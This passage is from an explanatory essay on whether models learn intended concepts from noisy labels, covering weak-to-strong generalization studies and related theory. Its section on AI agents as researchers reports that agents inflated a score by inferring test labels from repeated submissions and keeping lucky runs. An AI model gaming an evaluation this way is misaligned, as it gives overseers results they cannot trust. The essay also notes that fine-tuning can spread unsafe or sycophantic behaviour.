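These models are old and small by current standards, and the tests were mostly about grammar. A present-day language model very likely has a usable feature for abusiveness. It is much less clear whether the feature takes 20 bits or 2,000 to specify, and in the worked example this determines whether there is a window.

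### Whether fine-tuning prefers short rules

Even if the intended concept is short, the argument fails if fine-tuning has no preference for short rules. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, starting from a known failure of BERT. After training on pairs of sentences labelled by whether one implies the other, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences contain the same words. Overlap was a decent rule in the training data, where 90% of the pairs with this sort of overlap were labelled as implication. But BERT used it even though its representations contained the information for a better rule, since a probe can recover who followed whom from them with more than 90% accuracy.

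Lovering and colleagues suspected that models learned the worse rule because it was easier to extract. To test this, they trained small networks to classify sequences of ten numbers. A *target* feature determined the correct label, and a *spurious* feature, the presence of the number 2, usually accompanied the target. They varied how often the number 2 appeared without the target, since only those examples were evidence against using the number 2 as the rule.

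One target was the presence of the number 1, which is as easy to detect as the number 2. The network learned the right rule when only 0.1% of the examples contradicted the wrong one. Another target was whether the first and last numbers in the sequence were equal. This feature's description length was about a thousand times that of the spurious one, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the wrong rule. The team then fine-tuned several pretrained language models on 20 sets of artificial sentences, some grammatical and some not, and again found that the easier a feature was to extract after pretraining, the less evidence the model needed before using it.

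This is good evidence for a trade-off between length and fit, which the worked example assumes. But the target in these experiments fits every label, and the danger is that the learner will choose a simpler rule instead. When the labels are faulty, the intended concept is the rule with the worse fit, so it needs to be the simpler one. The preference for short rules therefore protects the intended concept only if the labellers' quirks are hard to express.

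The preference doesn't seem to be limited to training on labels. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* also reports it in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own outputs and receives a reward for good ones. This setup is closer to how developers use human ratings.

More recent work on *personas*, the characters that a model can adopt, also suggests that fine-tuning draws on broad features that a model already has. "Behave unsafely" and "behave unsafely when discussing this subject" fit training data on a single subject equally well, but the broad rule is shorter. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that unsafe or sycophantic behaviour spreads beyond the subject of the training data. The amount of spread followed a similar curve in five models, and standard methods for limiting how much training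 changes the weights made little difference. When one model was left out, the curve fitted to the others predicted its behaviour very well for sycophancy (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect) and moderately well for unsafe behaviour (0.67).

That result is only a correlation, but *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an intervention. The researchers first trained a model to respond to one prefix, a piece of text placed before the prompt, as it would respond to the default prefix. This brought the model's internal representations of the two prefixes' personas closer together. When they then taught the model a new behaviour under the first prefix, the behaviour spread more widely than it would have without the earlier training. What a model learns from examples therefore depends partly on how its features were arranged beforehand, as Wentworth's argument requires.

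None of this shows that training a network is literally a search for the shortest description. Yang and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether the preference for simplicity explains why large networks work so well on new data. In their own experiments on two standard image collections, they measured how many more bits it takes to record the labels using the network as it learns than using the finished network. This number had a correlation above 0.9 with how much worse the network did on new images than on its training images. So networks with shorter descriptions in this sense do generalize better. But generalizing better doesn't protect against learning the labellers' errors when the new labels come from the same faulty labellers.

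### Whether the labels are noisy enough

The weakest of the three premises is that the labels are too noisy for modelling the labeller to be worthwhile. Errors keep the window open only if the model can't predict them. In the worked example with half of the errors systematic, ten thousand labels would close the window unless the labeller's extra clause took more than about 2,500 bits to describe. That is enough to pick out roughly 125 separate features, and few blind spots are that complex.

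Better pretraining makes the difficulty worse. A reader of the essay objected that a system good enough at prediction to have a feature for human values would also have features for what people *say* about values, probably one for each of several groups. If the training data consist of what people say, one of those features will fit the data better than the feature for values does. Wentworth basically agreed, and said this was why he expected the plan to fail even if the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis is true. His 10–20% estimate came largely from this problem. Pretraining data from the internet also include a good deal of text about how companies hire labellers and what labellers get wrong.

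In the company's case, the model has to know the slang to recognize the insults its labellers miss. But knowing the slang also makes it easy for the model to copy their mistake, by learning the exception "unless the insult is slang". The argument works better for mistakes unrelated to what the messages say, such as carelessness late in the afternoon, because a model that sees only the messages can't tell when somebody labelled them.

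This suggests that the company could widen the window by using many labellers with different blind spots and not telling the model who labelled which message. Many of the errors would then be hard for the model to predict, though errors from blind spots that most of the labellers shared would still be predictable. The arithmetic shows only when copying the labellers' rule would be advantageous in training, so experiments are needed to find out how often training leads a model to copy it.

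### Rivals inside the window

The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if all three premises are true, because the intended concept and the labeller's rule are not the only candidates. Suppose "contains a swear word" agrees with 75% of the labels, compared with 80% for "abusive". It might also take only 10 bits to describe if the learner's code gives shorter names to the features it uses most, which is one way to express salience in bits. The swear-word rule saves more bits than it takes to describe after 53 labels, and "abusive" overtakes it only after about 112, so the window opens at 112 labels instead of 72.

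More labels help the learner reject this kind of rival, because the intended concept fits them better. But they also make the learner more likely to choose the labeller's rule over the intended concept, so a developer who doesn't know which rival is the greater threat can't tell whether to collect more.

Other rival concepts may match the intended one on every labelled example and differ only on later ones. For a system that learns human values, people's smiles or presses of a reward button might track what people want throughout training. More labels of the same kind would not distinguish these concepts from the intended one, so which one the model learns depends entirely on which it can describe more briefly.

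Developers would particularly like the argument to work for the concept of truth, since they want honest answers to questions they can't check. In 2026, researchers writing on the Alignment Science Blog of the AI company Anthropic stress-tested methods for getting such answers, including training on easier questions and training without outside labels. No method did reliably well on all three of the challenges they designed. The result shows that a strong pretrained model is not enough by itself, but it doesn't show whether the models lacked a simple feature for truth or had one that the training failed to pick out.

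### The objection from language

Another comment on *Alignment By Default* objects that the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis isn't needed if "human values" means whatever people mean by the phrase. A model whose training data include human language will have formed a concept that matches how people use the phrase. You might not even need labels, because you could give the model the words "human values" and see which features respond. The commenter didn't expect either this or labelled examples to work.

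The objection is stronger for "abusive", which is an ordinary word. A language model has seen it in a great many sentences and could hardly predict them without some feature for the concept. That would be true even if an alien or a robot raised without language lacked the concept. Language models presumably also have a convenient feature for the personality of a typical Scorpio, although astrology doesn't describe how personalities really vary. A model trained on a few dozen noisy labels for "typical Scorpio behaviour" might well learn the intended concept.

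For language models and concepts with common names, the objection shows that a short description need not come from naturalness. It is weaker against the argument as a whole, because text contains people's mistakes as well as their concepts. Language alone therefore gives no reason to expect the intended concept to have a shorter description than the labeller's rule. A model that had learned only how people use the word "abusive" would tend to make the same mistakes they do.

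The best reply is that abuse affects many things besides how people use the word. People who receive abusive messages get upset, answer angrily, block the sender, complain to friends or leave the site, whether or not a labeller would recognize the insult. In the theory's terms, information about abuse is redundant. If one group of labellers doesn't know some slang, that affects little except their own labels. For a model that has to predict all kinds of text, a feature that tracks abuse is therefore much more useful than one that tracks those labellers' habits, and the window requires this difference.

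But the reply covers only fairly local mistakes. If most people wrongly hear a certain dialect as aggressive, that mistake also affects how they respond, whom they block and what they complain about. Information about the mistake will then be as redundant in the text as information about abuse, and the mistake will probably be as short to describe. The hypothesis adds most to the explanation from language when the intended concept has consequences beyond what people say about it and the labellers' mistakes are specific to them.

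Image models pretrained without captions could help distinguish the two explanations. If such a model were trained on labels with the same systematic mistakes and recovered the intended categories as well as a model that had also learned from text, language could not be the main reason for the recovery.

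## Experiments in which strong models outperform their weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues published the founding study of weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems whose work they can't judge, and used small language models to stand in for the people. They cite Wentworth for the idea that networks tend to develop natural abstractions that are easier to *elicit*, meaning a little training or prompting is enough to make the network use them. Many of the study's results are relevant to that idea, although the study wasn't a test of it.

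### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The models all came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest had used roughly ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Each experiment compared a small supervisor, a larger student and a ceiling model on one of three kinds of task:

- *Language tasks*: 22 public sets of questions about ethics, common sense, the sentiment of a text and similar matters, all converted to a yes-or-no form in which guessing scores 50%.
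- *Chess puzzles*: the model reads the moves of a game so far and has to give the best next move. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000.
- *Reward modelling*: the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. Developers use such a *reward model* to score a chatbot's answers while training it. The data were comparisons that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT.

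Nearly all the students beat their supervisors, but the share of the gap they recovered varied a lot:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovery rises | Rewarding confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size | Recovery falls | Training through models of intermediate size |
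| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change | Further pretraining on the conversations |

The argument from natural concepts predicts the pattern for language tasks. A larger model should have better features for concepts like sentiment and common sense, so it should learn a more accurate concept from the same faulty labels.

The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't predict the pattern for chess. A larger model presumably has a better idea of what a good move is, yet with the weakest supervisors, the students' accuracy hardly rose with size. The accuracy of students trained on correct labels did rise, so larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap between their supervisor's accuracy and that ceiling. Some students did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning, so training on the weak labels had damaged an ability the model already had.

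Burns and colleagues got better results on chess puzzles by training a chain of increasingly large models. The weakest model trained a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. This helped the largest students most, but it made little difference to the language tasks and none to reward modelling. The large chess models could evidently learn good moves from imperfect labels, as long as the labels weren't too bad. That fits the idea of a window, in which labels have to be good enough to identify the concept, but the idea doesn't explain why a larger student should need better labels.

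### Rewarding confidence

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also changed what the student was training to match. Normally the target is the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes. With the *confidence loss*, the target is a mixture of the supervisor's probability and the student's own current answer, rounded to a plain yes (1) or no (0):

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's rounded answer

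For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own rounded prediction, rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Once it reaches 0.75, if the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3 and the student gives 0.9, which rounds to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. Ordinary training would have pulled the student down towards 0.3, but this target only pulls it from 0.9 towards 0.825.

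The confidence loss raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. In a few cases, the student's predictions agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it.

This is what you would expect if large models already had the intended concepts and small ones didn't, since reinforcing a model's own predictions only helps if they are good. But the confidence loss would reinforce a student's confident mistakes just as much. It also gives the student some information about the correct answers, because the rounding threshold moves so that exactly half the answers in each batch count as yes, and Burns and colleagues had balanced their data so that about half the correct answers were yes. They report that this made a significant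 difference in only a few settings.

### Which mistakes the students copied

Without the confidence loss, students usually agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 85% of the time, the student must repeat at least half of the supervisor's mistakes. The students were therefore learning much of the supervisors' labelling rule along with the intended concept.

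Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The argument from natural concepts predicts this if extra pretraining gives a model simpler features for common sense but not for the peculiar errors of a much smaller model. The result isn't strong evidence for the argument, because a student that is better at the task for any reason will tend to give the right answer where its supervisor is wrong.

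When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy in reward modelling often rose at first and then fell well before it had gone through the labels once. During this first pass every label is new to the student, so training longer is the same as having more labels. The fall therefore seems to happen once the student has enough labels to learn how the supervisor errs. Stopping at the best point would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels.

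In the most informative experiments, reported in the paper's appendix, Burns and colleagues constructed the supervisor's errors themselves. In one, they trained linear probes on a model's activations for a set of science questions. The supervisor probes could use only an initial subset of the activations, while the student probe could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor's rule exactly. The student hardly improved on its supervisors. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' errors with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random errors to the labels from a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student recovered roughly the original supervisor's accuracy, which means it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

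Another experiment on the language tasks varied which labels were wrong but kept the number of wrong labels the same. When the wrong labels were on the longest texts, the student learned to copy the errors much faster than it learned to copy a real supervisor's errors. When they were on random texts, the student often kept improving throughout training.

In the last of these experiments, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answers trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's. The students then recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, they recovered 4.6% instead of around 80%, although they still did reasonably well on a few tasks.

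Description lengths predict this result. "Repeat the answer in the prompt" is a very short rule that fits every label, so the intended concept never gives a shorter description, however many labels there are. The result is also a serious problem for any explanation that relies only on the student having the right concept. Both versions used the same pretrained student, with the same concepts, but it lost nearly all of its advantage over the supervisor when the labeller's rule was easy to learn. This is a concern because future models may easily learn to imitate people.

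### How easily the concept can be read

The argument also requires the pretrained model to have a simple feature for the intended concept. One way Burns and colleagues tested this was to put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. On many of the seven language tasks they tried, the largest models did about as well with these prompts as after fine-tuning. Five examples are too few to teach a model these tasks from scratch, so the prompts must have drawn on something the model already had. The researchers warn, though, that the pretraining data probably contained similar questions.

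Linear probes gave a more mixed answer. The researchers compared three ways of using correct labels:

- A probe on the pretrained model's final layer was right 72% of the time on average.
- A probe on the same model after fine-tuning on *weak* labels was right 78% of the time.
- Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

The first figure shows that the intended concept was often not a single clean direction in the final layer, so the premise of a simple feature held only partly. The second is more encouraging, because training on faulty labels had made the correct answers easier for the probe to read, closing 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers. Apparently the faulty labels had helped the student organize the right concept while its output still reproduced some of the supervisor's mistakes.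 The argument from natural concepts suggests that the student would organize the right concept, but it doesn't explain why the output would be less accurate than the probe.

A smaller experiment used images to rule out help from human language. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet. The students were two versions of DINO, a model that learns from images without labels, each with a linear probe trained on AlexNet's labels. The smaller version reached 60.7%, with a ceiling of 63.7%, and the larger reached 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%. They recovered 58% and 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and their own ceilings.

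So a student can improve on its supervisor without training on any text about the categories. That counts against the view that language models succeed only because people have already named the concepts for them. Language could still make a difference, since the student wasn't compared with one that had also trained on text.

### Why reward modelling is the awkward case

Of the three tasks, predicting which answer people prefer is the closest to human values, the original subject of Wentworth's argument. It also matters most in practice, because reward models shape how chatbots behave. If "a better answer" were a natural concept with a simple feature, students should have recovered much more than 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues list why this task differs from the language tasks as an open question.

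The scoring may explain part of the shortfall, because "correct" in this task means matching the choices of OpenAI's raters, who had their own quirks. All the reward models scored between about 60% and 72%, so either the raters' choices were hard to predict or the models were poor at predicting them. A student that had learned what makes an answer better would lose points whenever the raters preferred the worse answer. Some of the missing 90% may therefore be the raters' habits, which a company wouldn't necessarily want a model to learn.

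There is also evidence that the concept was present but not salient enough. Burns and colleagues continued pretraining the models on the text of the conversations and all the candidate answers, without showing them which ones people had preferred. This raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model got the same extra pretraining. When training was also stopped at the best moment, recovery reached 30% to 40%, about the level of the other tasks. If the argument from natural concepts is right, pretraining on relevant text should help, because it should give the model a simpler feature for the concept. But some of the candidate answers came from people or stronger models, so the students may also have learned from the text what good answers look like.

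### Labels from the model itself

A pretrained model that already has the intended concept might not need a supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with *internal coherence maximization*, which searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another.

Suppose there are four messages, two insults and two greetings. If the insults get "yes" and the greetings get "no", a model that knows about abuse can predict each label from the other three. If one insult and one greeting get "yes", it can't. The method scores a set of labels as follows:

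score = α × (sum of log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples)) − number of contradictions

The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both being labelled "correct". Without the penalty for contradictions, the method could score well by giving every example the same label.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

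1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. Fix any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2, sometimes picking examples that already have labels so that early mistakes can be corrected.

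The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its own labels and compared it with models trained on labels from outside:

| Task | Trained on its own labels | Trained on outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from one rater each) |
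| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The third row is especially relevant to reward modelling. The test labels were majority votes among four people, and the model matched those votes better when trained on its own labels than on individual raters' choices. People guessed right only 60% of the time on the blog posts, so the method isn't limited to concepts that people can apply well.

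Wen and colleagues also applied a version of the method to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, to label 5,000 pairs of answers. They trained a reward model on those labels and used that model to train a chatbot. The chatbot scored about the same on average as one trained using Anthropic's human labels, doing better on conversation and safety but worse on maths and programming. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they measure agreement with that model rather than directly with people.

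These results are good evidence for the first premise of the argument from natural concepts. A model that arrives at nearly the intended labels from scratch must already have had something close to the intended concept. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects the method to description length. The most coherent labels take the fewest bits to record given the pretrained model, so the method in effect searches for the concept with the shortest description.

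Wen and colleagues took correct labels and added random errors until they were exactly as accurate as the labels from their method. Models prompted with the method's labels did substantially better than models prompted with the randomly corrupted ones. This is surprising because Burns and colleagues had found random errors to be the least harmful kind. But they fine-tuned on thousands of labels, enough for random errors to average out. A prompt holds far fewer labels, and with so few, models seem to do better when all the labels follow one concept they recognize, even if that concept is slightly wrong.

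### When the most salient concept is the wrong one

The method can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with an imaginary person who likes any poem that mentions the sun. The model was asked only to judge which of two poems was better, and it matched that person's taste no better than chance. It surely had a simple feature for "mentions the sun", but nothing in the task indicated that this feature was relevant. A few labels from a supervisor would probably have been enough to indicate it.

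It would be more worrying if another concept were more salient than the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests for this in methods that use no labels or only labels for easier questions. It doesn't test internal coherence maximization itself, but it includes a method that needs less compute and gives labels of similar accuracy.

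In one test, the model had to tell right from wrong solutions to maths problems, and the prompt included a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that a person's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

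Another test used statements from a fact-checking website, in a dataset where truth was uncorrelated with political leaning (left or right). When the researchers asked in the prompt which statements were true, nearly every method still produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. Similarly, when they asked which comments on news sites were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

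Truth seems at least as natural a concept as political leaning, since almost any learner would need it. Naturalness therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will pick one concept over another, even when the prompt names it. Weak labels should help, because truth and political leaning were uncorrelated. A supervisor that was right about truth only 70% of the time would still have provided plenty of evidence that the labels didn't track political leaning. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training, so this is only a prediction.

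### Moral judgements

Moral concepts are a harder test of whether pretrained models already have the concepts their supervisors intend. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied internal coherence maximization to four openly available models. On 2,024 everyday judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, the models' own labels matched people's answers at least 81% of the time. Fine-tuning on those labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

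The next experiments used four kinds of moral question from the ETHICS collection. The method helped most with common sense questions, where the small model Mistral 7B went from 67% to 96%. It helped second most with questions about duties and fairness, where Llama 3.1 8B went from about 58% to 80%. It helped much less with utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. The same Llama model went from 52% to 60% on these, and a much larger one went from 76% to 82%.

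The method also made the models more consistent about who has rights. Alizadeh and colleagues gave them thousands of statements such as "women have the right to equal pay", varying the group and the right. Pretrained models answered wrongly 12% of the time, and commercial-style chat versions did so 10% of the time. With the method, the error rate was 4%.

This is some evidence that models have learned widely shared moral judgements well enough to apply them without labels. But the answers counted as correct are the views of crowd workers. For most of ETHICS, these workers were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, whose views are also common in the models' training text. High agreement shows that the models can predict what such people tend to say, but very different learners might still reach different judgements.

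### Whether the lesson transfers

If a student has learned what "helpful" means, it should also recognize helpful answers in other conversation datasets. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using Llama and Qwen reward models with 1 to 2 billion parameters as supervisors and ones with 8 billion as students. They trained each supervisor-student pair on one preference dataset, then tested it on others that covered the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness, but came from different raters and prompts.

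Students that beat their supervisors on the data they had trained on often lost much of that advantage on other data. One Qwen student scored 1.48 percentage points above its supervisor on the harmlessness data it had trained on, but only 0.52 points above it on another dataset. Another, trained with a confidence loss, recovered 1,537% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling on its training dataset, but did slightly worse than its supervisor on a different one. The percentage is so large only because the supervisor and the ceiling were almost equal.

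These students seem to have learned, in part, what the raters of one collection liked, which is a version of the labeller's rule. Alternatively, "helpful" may mean somewhat different things in different collections, in which case no single concept would fit them all.

Le and colleagues got better transfer by adding a training penalty for moving the student's internal numbers away from those of the pretrained model. In one case, this raised the student's lead over its supervisor on unfamiliar data from 0.60 to 4.41 percentage points. The argument from natural concepts predicts this improvement, since staying close to the pretrained model should preserve a broad concept of helpfulness it already had. But the improvement wasn't reliable, and a Qwen student trained with the penalty still did 2.61 points worse than its supervisor on one of the other sets. Burns and colleagues had also tried several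 ways of limiting how much training changes the student and found no benefit, but they mostly tested on the same kind of data they trained on.

### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

Since students filter out some of their supervisor's errors and keep others, the most accurate supervisor doesn't always produce the best student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proved this for a simple case, in which the student's predictions depend linearly on its training labels.

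Their example compares two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, made up of one part of size 4 and another of size 1. The student can express only one of these parts, and it would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. If it can express only the part of size 1, its total error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the supervisors' error. If it can express only the part of size 4, its total error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher.

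For the company with the abusive messages, this suggests that careless labellers who know the slang could be better teachers than careful ones who don't. The careless ones might make more mistakes, but their mistakes would be harder for the model to learn.

The company can't always tell which supervisors are better from unlabelled messages and the supervisors' answers. Li and Cai constructed two situations in which this evidence is identical, but the student should give the first supervisor 5/8 of the weight and the second 3/8 in one, and do the reverse in the other. The company needs some correct labels to tell the situations apart, though the number depends on how much the evidence leaves undetermined and may be small. The proofs don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network, but the appendix experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest similar conclusions.

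*DC-W2S* selects individual labels instead of supervisors. It sorts the labels by whether several supervisors agree on them and whether those supervisors also tend to agree about similar examples. This could remove careless mistakes, but it can't reveal mistakes that all the supervisors make.

### AI agents as the researchers

AI systems doing the research achieved the largest reported recovery of the gap on chat preferences. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days adjusting four published methods, recovering 23% of the gap at best. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. Anthropic put the cost at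 about $18,000.

Several of the agents' best ideas relied on what the student already knew:

- One method looked for a direction in the student's internal numbers that separated contradictory answers, without using any labels. It then gave more weight to the supervisor's labels where the two agreed. Together with further training for consistency, this recovered 93% of the gap.
- Another estimated how likely the supervisor was to be wrong about each example, and combined that with the student's own opinion to produce better labels. It recovered 78%.
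- A third kept only the half of the labels that best fitted the way the student already arranged the examples, for instance because similar examples had the same label. It recovered 75%.

If these methods work for the reasons they appear to, the student already had a fairly good concept of a better answer, and ordinary fine-tuning had failed to bring it out. Reward modelling would then be much less of a problem for the first premise of the argument from natural concepts. But the result would also count against the idea that models learn the intended concept by default, since bringing it out took a lot of deliberate effort. The third method also has an obvious weakness. If the student can recognize slang, wrong labels on slang insults will form a neat pattern in its internal numbers, and the method may well keep those labels.

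The 97% should be read with some caution, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Some also worked out correct test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new tasks. The best method also worked for checking maths and computer programs, while the other worked only for maths.

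They also tried the method for estimating the supervisor's errors when training Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data about which answers people found helpful. It improved accuracy by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. The method requires the student to have clear preferences of its own, but the pretrained model's preferences between pairs of answers were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect this was because they prompted the model to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

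## Explanations of weak-to-strong generalization that need no shared concepts

A student can outperform its supervisor even if it has never encountered the intended concept. Since 2024, several groups have proved this for models of training simple enough to work out exactly what a student learns. The proofs rely on different conditions, most of which concern the data or the training procedure, not concepts.

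### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

Suppose the company's labellers miss a slang insult but mark most paraphrases of it as abusive, because the paraphrases use ordinary words. A model that tends to give paraphrases the same answer can't match all of these labels. It matches the most labels by calling the whole group abusive, which corrects the labellers' mistake on the slang insult.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this idea into a theorem. They first define the *neighbours* of each example, which might be its paraphrases. Then they take all the examples with the same correct answer, such as all the abusive messages, and separate the ones the supervisor labelled correctly from the ones it got wrong. The data have *expansion* of strength c if every large enough group G of correctly labelled examples satisfies

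share of mislabelled examples with a neighbour in G > c × share of correctly labelled examples that are in G

Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20% of the abusive messages and c is 0.8. The student gets 90% of the correctly labelled messages right, and it gives all the neighbours of those messages the same answer. These neighbours include more than 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, of the mislabelled messages, so the student gets those right. Its overall error rate is below 0.1 × 80% + 0.28 × 20%, or 13.6%.

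The theorem itself doesn't require anyone to know where the student is right. If the student always treats neighbours alike and fits the labels reasonably well, then

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

where α is the supervisor's error rate. The last term becomes negative when c is above 2/3. Another version of the theorem covers students that treat only *most* neighbours alike, which is more realistic.

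Lang and colleagues tried this on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear probe on a pretrained language model. For negative reviews, the measured expansion was 0.85, and the student was wrong 4% of the time, compared with 11% for the supervisor. For positive reviews, the expansion was only 0.50, and the student did slightly worse than the supervisor (35% against 33%). The student's figures are the worst of five training runs. On reviews that the supervisor had left unlabelled, the student's error rates were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

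A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then match every label, including the wrong ones, and have to guess about the remaining reviews. The company would have a similar problem if slang insults mostly resembled other slang insults, because few mislabelled examples would have correctly labelled neighbours.

The choice of which inputs count as neighbours may still depend on concepts. A student that treats paraphrases alike represents some of what messages mean, which is much of what the argument from natural concepts assumes.

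### Hard cues that appear beside easy ones

Labellers who recognize an ordinary insult but not a slang one will still correctly mark a message containing both as abusive, and the model can learn from that message that the slang is abusive too. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) argues that learning from such overlapping examples leads to the expansion that Lang and colleagues' theorem requires.

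*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) follows this process through the training of a small image network. Each artificial image has two patches with signals that depend on the label and one patch of noise. For a given label, an easy signal always looks the same, while a hard signal may be either a certain pattern or its exact negative. The supervisor adds up all the patches using one set of weights, so the two versions of the hard signal cancel out and it can do no better than chance on that signal. The student has many sets of weights, so it can learn to detect each version separately.

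In one experiment, 40% of the images had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. The supervisor was right 85% of the time. The student started from random weights, and its success depended on how many images the supervisor labelled:

- With 75 images, the student memorized the noise in each one. It matched every label but did about as well as the supervisor on new images.
- With 2,000 images, it still memorized a lot of noise, but it also learned the hard signal well enough to beat the supervisor.
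- With 20,000 images, it learned both signals before it had memorized much noise and soon reached almost perfect accuracy on new images. Further training made it match more of the supervisor's mistakes, and its accuracy fell.

Oh and colleagues prove that when labels are scarce, the number of images the student needs is inversely proportional to the square of the share of images with both signals, so halving that share quadruples the number needed. When labels are plentiful, they prove that the student succeeds early, but not that it gets worse later. They suggest that once the student fits the correct labels, the wrong ones account for most of the remaining changes to its weights.

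They saw a similar rise and fall with pairs of handwritten digits, where the hard signals were very faint digits. The student was 1.4 percentage points worse than its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. Results varied by up to four points between runs, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The argument from description lengths also implies that extra labels can eventually do harm. But it attributes the early success to a concept the student already has, whereas Oh and colleagues' student learned the hard signal entirely from the supervisor's labels.

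### What the student cannot copy

A student may also improve because it is unable to reproduce some of its supervisor's mistakes. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, define the *misfit* as the average squared difference between the supervisor's answers and those of the trained student. If errors are also average squared differences, their main theorem is

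student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

For example, suppose four messages have correct abuse scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the supervisor gives them 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The student can't distinguish the first message from the second or the third from the fourth, so the closest it can get to the supervisor's scores is the average of each pair, which gives 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. The supervisor's error is 0.09 and the misfit is 0.025. The student's error is 0.065, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

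The proof is short. Think of each set of answers as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between the answers. Let W be the supervisor's answers, T the correct ones and S the student's. The theorem makes three assumptions: the student could in principle give the answers T, any mixture of two sets of answers it could give is also one it could give, and S is the closest it can get to W. Every point S + t(T − S), with t between 0 and 1, is therefore also available to the student, and none of them is closer to W than S is:

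|W − S|² ≤ |W − S|² − 2t (W − S)·(T − S) + t² |T − S|²

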